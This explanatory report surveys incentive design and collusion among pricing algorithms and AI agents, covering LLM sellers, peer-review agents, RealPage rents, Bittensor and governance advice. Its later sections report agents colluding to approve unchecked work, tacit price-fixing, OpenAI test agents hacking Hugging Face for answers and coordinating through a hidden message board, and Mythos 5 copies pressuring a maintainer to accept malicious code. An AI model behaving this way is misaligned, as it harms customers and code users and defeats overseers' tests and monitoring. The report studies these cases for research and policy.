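In the rich version, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival, compared with only 2 percent for the mix of selfish and altruistic starting instructions.

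Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. The information alone raised the average only to 17.6, while the vote alone raised it to 27.1. Copying successful members can backfire in a fishery, because the most successful member in the short term may be the one overfishing.

It is unclear whether the vote's effect was a response to incentives. The winning rule appeared in every member's next prompt, and language models are trained to follow instructions, so they may have obeyed it without weighing the consequences of breaking it. The evidence on punishment is even weaker. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off for simple programmed agents, cooperation collapsed. But the comparisons between groups of language models always allowed punishment, so they didn't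 test whether the threat of it made any difference.

### When a language model judges the results

Under the wagering scheme, a model's own forecast isn't used to calculate the score it has to beat. A company loses this protection if it asks a language model to read several advisers' reports, choose a plan and later decide who advised well, because a persuasive report may affect the model's verdict on the adviser who wrote it.

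Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calculates how much of this influence a payment scheme can tolerate. Advice should affect the company's decision, but the adviser shouldn't be able to affect the standard that determines their pay. Let m be the least that an honest adviser gains over a dishonest one when the judge is independent, and let D be the most an adviser could gain from swaying the decision itself. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payment, and let ε be the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from an independent judge's. Honesty remains best if

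m > D + 2Lε

Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, honesty is worth at least $12, and the adviser has no stake in the decision. If ε is 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is $10 and the guarantee holds. At 7 points it is $14, and the guarantee fails. The factor of 2 is needed because a faulty judge can both underpay the honest report and overpay the dishonest one. Della Penna proves that no smaller factor is enough in every case.

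Higher payments don't solve this problem, because doubling them raises both the value of honesty, to $24, and the possible effect of the faulty judge, to $28. Higher payments do help against an adviser's outside interests. If ε is 5 points and the adviser would gain $5 from a particular decision, tripling the payments leaves a margin of $6, which exceeds that gain.

Random audits can also help. If the company uses an independent judgment with probability p, the effective ε falls to (1 − p)ε. In the example with 7 points, the company would have to audit slightly more than one report in seven. Advisers must not be able to predict or influence which reports it audits.

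Hiring more advisers can weaken each one's incentive to be honest if their pay depends only on the group's verdict and the true outcome. Suppose each adviser has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and the verdict follows the majority. One adviser's report changes the verdict only when the others are evenly split. If payments range from $0 to $100, honest reporting raises an adviser's expected pay by at most about $10 in a group of 11, and at most about a tenth of a cent in a group of 101.

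If the company instead pays $100 to each adviser who agrees with the majority of the others, honesty is worth about $32 with 11 advisers and approaches $40 as the group grows. This works because no adviser's report counts toward the majority that determines their own pay. But advisers who all write the same thing without doing any research would each collect $100 every time, and Della Penna acknowledges that the analysis doesn't solve collusion.

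Della Penna's results are theorems, and someone would have to measure ε for a real judge before applying them. Two findings suggest that ε isn't zero. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, which Della Penna cites, found that language models favor text they recognize as their own. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, deceptive models fooled much smaller judges.

### Responding to a reward or just combining answers better

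The wagering experiment demonstrates a better way to combine answers, because it changed only the weight given to each answer and not the participants' behavior. The peer prediction scores that Qiu and colleagues used to detect deception didn't change behavior either. Their training experiment did change a model's behavior, as training teams on shared or divided credit can. Such rewards are therefore useful to developers, but a finished model won't necessarily seek the same reward when a user offers it.

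The clearest evidence that models respond to payoffs they know about is GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in Malenfant's game, although Claude Fable 5 often acted against its own payoff there. None of the experiments described here tested peer prediction in a comparable way. Researchers could do so by explaining the scoring rule to a group of models, having them answer many questions and showing them their scores after each one. The models might learn to report what they believe, or to agree on something easier, such as always choosing the longest option.

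## Experiments on collusion among pricing algorithms and AI agents

Two members of a team can defeat Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments in a single round by exaggerating together. When the same members interact repeatedly, they may not need to make a deal, because each can respond to what the others did before. Economists study this kind of collusion with a repeated pricing game.

Suppose four shops sell similar products that cost them $1 apiece. Every week, each of 1,000 customers buys from one of the shops or buys nothing. If shop i charges pᵢ dollars, its share of the customers is

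exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

The sum covers all four shops, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used this formula to test language models as sellers. The table shows what the shops earn in a week.

| Prices | Shop 1 earns | Each other shop earns |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.33 | $81 | $81 |
| All charge $2.05 | $201 | $201 |
| Shop 1 charges $1.50, the others $2.05 | $341 | $79 |

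The competitive price is $1.33, because at that price no shop can earn more in a single week if it alone changes its price. The monopoly price is $2.05, which is what someone who owned all four shops would charge.

If the shops met only once, shop 1 would gain $140 by undercutting the monopoly price. But suppose every shop charges $2.05 until somebody undercuts, and $1.33 forever after. Shop 1 would then gain $140 in the first week and lose $120 in each later week, so it would be worse off by the third. If the chance of there being another week is always δ, keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when

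201/(1 − δ) ≥ 341 + 81δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 54 percent, and 56 percent is enough to deter every other price cut too. The threat is credible because once the others charge $1.33, a shop does best to charge $1.33 too. The threat fails if everyone knows which week is the last. Rational shops would all undercut in that week whatever happened earlier, so undercutting the week before would lose them no later profit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

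### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy by themselves. Two sellers in a similar market each used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring, given recent prices. After every round, the program corrects its estimate for the price it just charged, and it occasionally tries a random price. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then slowly returned to the higher price.

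Calvano and colleagues regarded this punishment, rather than high prices alone, as the mark of collusion, because sellers might also charge too much through a "failure to optimize".

Other researchers suspected that some algorithms were failing in that way. Karsten Hansen and colleagues noted in 2021 that two identical programs without randomness always try the same prices at the same time. If all four shops tried $1.50 in the same week, each would earn $121 instead of $201 and learn that low prices earn less. None would learn that cutting its price alone earns $341. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that programs could also reach high prices because they explored too little, even when they had too little memory to punish competitors. John Asker and colleagues found that prices depended on whether a program also learned from what it would have earned at other prices.

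Experimenting in step can't explain why Calvano's programs responded to one price cut with another, so each side may be right about different algorithms. Better programs might lower prices if high prices come from poor learning, but they might reach high prices sooner if those prices come from a successful strategy.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, although both sides of this dispute had assumed that one or the other was necessary. In the paper's model, one seller first adopts a "no-regret" program, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. A second seller then chooses prices in its own interest.

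Suppose one customer per round will pay up to $100 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, and production costs nothing. The second seller charges either $49 or $100 each round, with equal probability. The first seller could charge $48 and sell every time, or charge $99 and sell half the time, for an average of $49.50 per round. A no-regret program therefore learns to charge $99. The customer pays $49 in half the rounds and $99 in the rest, or $74 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. The second seller averages $24.50 per round.

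The second seller's coin toss doesn't depend on what the first seller does, so it can't serve as a threat. If the second seller tried to earn more by charging $98 every time, the first would learn to charge $97, and the price would start to fall.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices stay high whenever the second seller does at least as well as it would by choosing prices at random. They can guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical evidence suggests the fraction is about 74 percent or more. Prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use programs that meet a stricter version of the no-regret condition. A regulator who checked only one seller's program could therefore miss the problem.

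Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has long relied on banning secret deals between sellers. Banning programs that make threats would cover more cases, but it would still allow programs that set prices by coin toss.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they can set prices, so few businesses seemed likely to use them. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximize its long-run profit and didn't mention price wars or retaliation. The agents saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for themselves, but couldn't talk to each other.

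Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first version set higher prices and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the researchers asked these agents whether undercutting would increase sales, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they weren't missing the information that the second version added.

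Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They went back to an early round, erased an agent's notes and inserted a plan to avoid price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, the price fell by about as much. Erasing the notes can't explain both changes, so the agents evidently acted on the plans. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars.

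The agents punished price cuts only mildly. For every dollar its rival had cut in the previous round, an agent lowered its own price by about 10 cents with the first prompt and about 2 cents with the second. Under the paper's demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from $1.93 to $1.63 would earn about 15 percent more, even after its rival responded at the 10-cent rate. These rates are averages, so the agents might have reacted more sharply to a sudden large cut. Still, they seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected a price war worse than any they had seen.

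In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said no, so sellers also can't rule out the problem by asking the model.

Agents that can talk to each other reach agreements quickly. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one read a public board and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also match prices under competition, and Anthropic didn't publish the prices.

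### Who raises prices and who profits

Real competitors may use different models, which could make silent coordination harder. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) says price signals alone are unlikely to be enough for dissimilar sellers to coordinate when they disagree about the terms. Lee tested this by having four inexpensive models run the four shops in the market: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination in the table played 20 games of 200 rounds without communicating. The second column gives average profit over the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit.

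| Sellers | Profit | Average price | Games in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35 | $2.06 | 1 |
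| Two Claude, two GPT | −4 | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2 | $1.41 | 5 |

Sellers can earn low profits even when they don't compete. In 14 of the 20 games with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that most customers bought nothing.

Gemini tended to push prices up. It opened at $3.00 in every game, while Claude always opened at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed theirs, so the market stayed near the level it had reached. As a result, two DeepSeek sellers ended up with much higher prices when competing with two Gemini sellers than DeepSeek reached on its own.

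But DeepSeek gained more from those prices than Gemini did. The Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. The lower price brought DeepSeek enough extra customers to score 87 on the profit scale, compared with Gemini's 59. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one seller from each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

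The threat of a price war seems to have played little part in these markets. After round 30, Gemini sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. In four of the all-Gemini games, everyone stayed at the opening price of $3.00. At that price, each shop in the example would earn $34 a week, less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as stable cooperation. Their behavior looks more like inertia than strategy, though customers pay the high price either way. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and stronger models may be quicker to notice that undercutting is profitable.

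### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents can also collude by letting each other break rules. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked computer code for bugs and then judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the full log of what the partner had done. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents could send only two messages of 200 characters each, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting everything.

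The rewards favored breaking it. An agent earned 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work was correct and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work was. Most of the work was sound, so approving it usually earned points. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had approved each other's unchecked work twice, then resumed from it under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which both agents approved, for 15 saved histories per model.

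| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents learn of it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
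| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never approved each other's work, so the reward started the collusion but wasn't needed to keep it going. Some Gemini and DeepSeek pairs had explicitly agreed to relax the rule and kept to the agreement after the reward stopped.

Although the results for replacing one agent are zeros, the two partners behaved differently. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomer never approved unchecked work, but the old agent still did so in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve unchecked work too. Pairs with one experienced Gemini agent were colluding again within five tasks in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion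 also returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different company.

According to a 2022 study that Cahyono cites, collusion between Q-learning programs breaks down when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. The language models had instead come to treat a summary as good enough, whoever sent it.

Collusion almost stopped when Cahyono removed its cause. The agents learned that full logs could now be sent, and one partner's work was deliberately faulty. Agents that had colluded before approved the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. The test used only faulty work, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have insisted on the log when the work was sound.

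The persistence may not carry over to other tasks. In a small trial with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped cut mutual approval to 1 task in 25.

### What happened when researchers tried to stop it

**Changing payoffs.** The 10-point penalty still left a pair of agents with something to gain from colluding. Suppose each agent's work is sound 90 percent of the time. For its own verdict, an agent then averages 9 − 10 = −1 point if it approves and 1 point if it rejects, so approving lowers its own score by 2 points. But approval also helps the partner. If both approve, each averages 8 points, and if both reject, each averages 2. The penalty would have had to exceed 16 points for the pair to score higher by rejecting. Even so, the same penalty worked much better on GPT-6-Luna when a message explained its purpose.

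Asking agents to value the future less didn't help either. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that early profit was better than later profit, which should weaken the threat of a future price war. The average price fell only from $1.69 to $1.68, and the agents mentioned price wars more often.

Replacing one colluding agent isn't enough to stop collusion while the incentive to collude remains. In Cahyono's pilot with two competing sellers, replacing one disrupted the shared price, but only because newcomers started with even higher prices. Having sellers run on different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets averaged 31 on the profit scale and single-model markets averaged 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers did much better in the market with one of each model, but adding Gemini to a market of Claude or DeepSeek sellers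 seems to have made collusion worse.

**Clearing memory.** Erasing both agents' memories ended mutual approval in every pair when the reward was also removed. If the reward continued, the agents still approved each other's work in 12 percent of tasks for GPT-6-Luna, 16 percent for Gemini and 79 percent for DeepSeek. Erasing only the old conversations stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding but had no effect on DeepSeek.

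**Public rules with penalties.** *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller system of enforcement. Two firms chose how much of each of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over one product. Some runs had no rules, some had a ban on collusion in the prompt, and some had public rules that a program enforced with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent, with a minimum of $200.

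Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the 90 runs without rules, 44 percent of those with only the ban and 5.6 percent of those with enforcement. The ban's effect varied by model, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, and enforcement reduced collusion in both.

The paper gives a simple condition for deterrence:

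pS ≥ π_C − π_N

Here p is the chance that the enforcer detects collusion, S is the resulting loss to the firm, and the right-hand side is the extra profit from colluding in one round. In the market of four shops, colluding earns each shop an extra $120 a week. If the enforcer has a 25 percent chance of catching a colluding shop each week, the penalty must cost the shop at least $480.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under enforcement also read a notice every round about what the program monitored, whether they were in trouble and how to recover, and language models might follow such guidance even without fines. Researchers could test this by sending the same notices without charging fines. The program also monitored the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while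 colluding in some other way.

Designers can also try to change the competition itself. Cahyono cites work in which a single seller using a no-regret program broke up collusion among algorithms. But the coin-toss example shows that such a program can keep prices high when a rival exploits how it learns. Other studies Cahyono cites reduced collusion by requiring deposits that agents lost if caught colluding, or by monitoring and restricting their messages.

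### Why cooperation and collusion are hard to separate

Collusion requires many of the same skills as teamwork, such as predicting what others will do, keeping to an arrangement and forgoing a quick gain for a later one. In Anthropic's pricing game, one agent told its competitors that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches." The same message would have helped the agents that searched software for security flaws avoid duplicating work. Sellers who divide a market raise prices for their customers, but agents can divide up a search for bugs without harming anyone.

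A monitor that looks only at the agents' behavior can therefore mistake one for the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this among the open problems in preventing collusion. Their enforcement program flags specialization as a warning sign. This makes sense for two firms that are supposed to compete, but the program would also flag a well-organized team of programmers.

Blocking communication has a similar drawback. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could help agents agree on how to use a crowded system without flooding it with requests, but the sellers in its experiment used a private channel to fix prices. A forum that people can read would make explicit price-fixing agreements easier to catch, though sellers could still match prices they can all see.

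Training agents to be less cooperative could make useful teams worse, and similar agents don't always cooperate. In an Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with the others or betray them. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

Agents that break a rule together may be cooperating reasonably if the rule makes their work impossible. Cahyono calls it a sensible adaptation to accept summaries when a rule requires a full log that nobody can send. In a further test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents that had stopped following the rule whether their partners had sent the log. None lied to protect a partner, even though the partner lost 10 points when an agent told the truth.

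## Records of AI agents and algorithms in real use

Since 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a public database almost immediately, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data let pricing software track nearby rivals' prices minute by minute. Vendors began promoting AI pricing tools to German stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to examine what happened to margins, the gap between a station's price and the wholesale price.

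Stations don't disclose what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from how they set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt shifts in how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices followed crude oil costs and the local weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

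Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just as a better manager takes over. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help pay for the equipment, and its decision shouldn't depend on events at any one station. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

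The increase depended on competition. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported these results:

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No clear change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents per liter (about 38%) |

Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by 4 cents per liter, or €2 on a 50-liter tank. The published study found the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

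### How else German margins could have risen

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. This delay is consistent with programs slowly learning to keep prices high, as Q-learning programs do in simulations. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this result comes from the method, which identified adopters partly by their faster response to rivals. The method less easily explains why the change appeared for cuts but not for increases.

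*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that pricing software can also raise prices without learned collusion if it lets firms respond to each other quickly. A station gains little by cutting its price if its neighbor will match the cut within minutes. But in the paper's model, prices can also rise when only one firm has the better technology, and the German data show no such rise.

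Brands may also have changed more than their software. If a headquarters had told its stations in 2017 to stop undercutting their neighbors, the researchers could have mistaken the new policy for a new program. They also never observed the programs directly. The Danish vendor a2i Systems told the researchers it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had reported that its software was available there.

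The estimated overall effect depends on how the researchers identified adopters. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted 30 percent of stations as adopters and put the average increase at 9 percent. The review *Algorithmic collusion* rated an even earlier version as only "weak positive" evidence. The estimate for markets where everyone adopted changed less, from 38 percent in the draft to almost 40 percent in the final version.

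*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses detailed data on which software Swedish stations used from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. With so few adopters, hardly any can have competed against another AI, so this finding doesn't contradict the German result.

### Landlords with the same adviser

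Competitors may not need to learn to coordinate if they all follow recommendations from the same program. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of RealPage's programs used private data from competing landlords, such as new leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that special rules in the software tended to push rents above the competitive level.

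*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tracked which apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. So the software made rents follow the market more closely, which could benefit renters in bad times.

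But where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Rising costs could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, rents were more consistent with users of the same program maximizing their joint profit than with each maximizing its own. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

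They estimate that joint pricing raised rents on about 4.2 million apartments by an average of $25 a month. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion, and slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the monthly figure at $53. The study doesn't detect any act of collusion. Landlords who pool data may change their rents just because they know more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate this effect from that of coordination.

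No court has decided who was right. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without a financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). With limited exceptions, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old and can't come from active leases. It also can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported that the court approved the settlement in May, though the article calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its text.

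In a separate case, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Other cases brought smaller sums, such as $9.3 million from two landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

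The renters' settlement covers leases from October 2018 to November 2025. If joint pricing brought in an extra $25 a month per apartment throughout those 85 months, it brought in about $8.9 billion, roughly 25 times the settlement. A landlord who loses such a case also faces legal costs and the new restrictions, but one who believed the estimate might still think the risk worthwhile.

### Agents that trade and work for people

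Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that included a comparison group. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents haggled for a week in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

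Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

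The extra $27 for the bike came from the buyer, so it didn't make the group richer. The additional deals are different because a trade that both sides want creates value. Anthropic didn't report the total value each market created, so we can't tell whether stronger agents made the group better off or mainly took a larger share for their owners.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to Opus about one time in six. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on how often it sold or on the prices it got, after allowing for higher asking prices.

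People who can't tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it, so competition among providers may do little to protect them. But the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending Anthropic's money. The market lasted a week and wasn't especially competitive, so agents had little reason to form cartels or deceive one another.

Agents in the AI Village, which the organization Sage started in April 2025, work together on longer projects in public. Models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. In their first project, they raised about $2,000 for charity. They later organized a story reading in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended, although they lost time over a contact list that didn't exist. Human viewers gave the agents advice, and a volunteer helped at the event. Nobody gave a single agent the same project for comparison,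 and the agents weren't paid, so the Village is better evidence of how groups of agents go wrong than of how rewards affect them.

### A network that pays models by one another's scores

Bittensor pays cryptocurrency to independent operators of AI models. It consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as forecasting or writing text. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of currency that it and its backers have committed.

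The standard rule for combining the scores is called Yuma consensus. Each validator i divides a total of 1 among the miners, giving wᵢⱼ to miner j. The program then finds cⱼ, the highest score for miner j that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to it. If sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, miner j's reward is proportional to

Σ sᵢ min(wᵢⱼ, cⱼ)

Suppose validator 3 secretly owns miner C and gives it the full score.

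| | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 (40% of stake) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Validator 2 (35%) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Validator 3 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest score with half the stake behind it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the miners' reward | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Miner C earns nothing. Unlike a bidder who uses several names in an auction, validator 3 can't gain by opening more accounts, because splitting its stake doesn't increase it. But if validator 1 also gave C the full score, the two validators would hold 65 percent of the stake and C would collect the entire reward.

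Validators earn more when they back the miners that the consensus rewards. Like simple peer prediction, this pays for agreement, and a validator can agree with the others by copying their published scores without testing any miner. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, responded to such copying in 2024 by letting subnets keep new scores secret for a time. Copiers then have to use old scores, but they lose little if the miners' quality rarely changes.

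In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined public records from all 64 subnets then active. Both stake and rewards were highly concentrated, and rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of participants' work. Lui and Sun proposed capping stakes, so that more participants would have to collude to control a subnet. They work for FLock, another decentralized AI company, so they have an interest in finding faults. Such records also can't show why two validators gave the same scores. The validators may have colluded, one may have copied the other, or both may have tested the miners honestly and agreed.

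### Agents that were meant to work separately

In August 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in their tests had coordinated when they were meant to work separately. Anderson describes both incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They found a way to leave one another messages, shared methods and began calling themselves a "swarm". Some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI once unknowingly cleared their message board, and the agents eventually set it up again.

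In the British tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in separate runs communicated through public websites, and Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source program to accept malicious code.

This was collusion even though no agent paid another. Each could do better on its test by using what others had found, and sharing took almost no effort. The sharing also made the tests a poor measure of ability, because 50 agents that share one answer provide little more evidence than one agent.

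OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as sub-agents under a coordinator played an important part. Deferring to a coordinator helps a team divide its work, but an agent that has learned to defer may also drop its own task when other agents suggest a different one. Developers would have to teach agents to follow a coordinator with real authority and ignore other agents that merely sound confident. Anderson warns that agents trained to stick firmly to their own tasks may take extreme actions or resist correction.

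The evidence for this explanation is thin. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of these agents with similar ones that lacked the training. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to know how much the group changed them. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Anderson expects groups like this to develop increasingly ambitious goals, but OpenAI's agents kept pursuing the answers to their test.

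We know about these incidents only because the testers chose to disclose them. Neither account gives the number of similar runs that ended without contact between agents, so outsiders can't calculate how often such contact happens. An organization that reports more incidents may have worse agents, or it may just look harder for incidents and be more open about them.

### What public bodies advise

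Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give organizations a way to decide which risks they can handle themselves. They wrote the report for the Australian government, which published it in August. It sorts groups of agents by how much common authority they are under:

| Level | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization controls every agent | An insurer's own agents process its claims |
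| Federated governance | Several organizations agree on shared rules | Companies' agents trade on a common marketplace |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents deal with strangers on the internet |

Organizations should work out which level they are dealing with, choose controls that fit it and decide whether to use the agents at all. They should then keep reviewing the system and recognize the limits of their control. The report identifies gaps that no single organization can close, but leaves policy recommendations to governments.

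These levels also determine which incentive schemes are possible. The scoring scheme of Bergemann and colleagues needs a designer who can set every agent's reward, as one organization could for its own agents. In a marketplace, each company trains and instructs its own agents, but the operator can charge fees, require deposits or exclude cheats. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can do even that. Even an organization that controls every agent can miss what they do, as OpenAI missed the message board used by the agents in its own test.

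Regulators can restrict what pricing software knows or how it behaves. The RealPage settlement mostly restricts what the software knows. Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries targets communication between firms, so a company doesn't break it just by adopting software that learns to keep prices high. They suggest that authorities find out which programs gas stations use and test suspicious ones in simulated markets, although testing only for threats would miss the coin-tossing seller.
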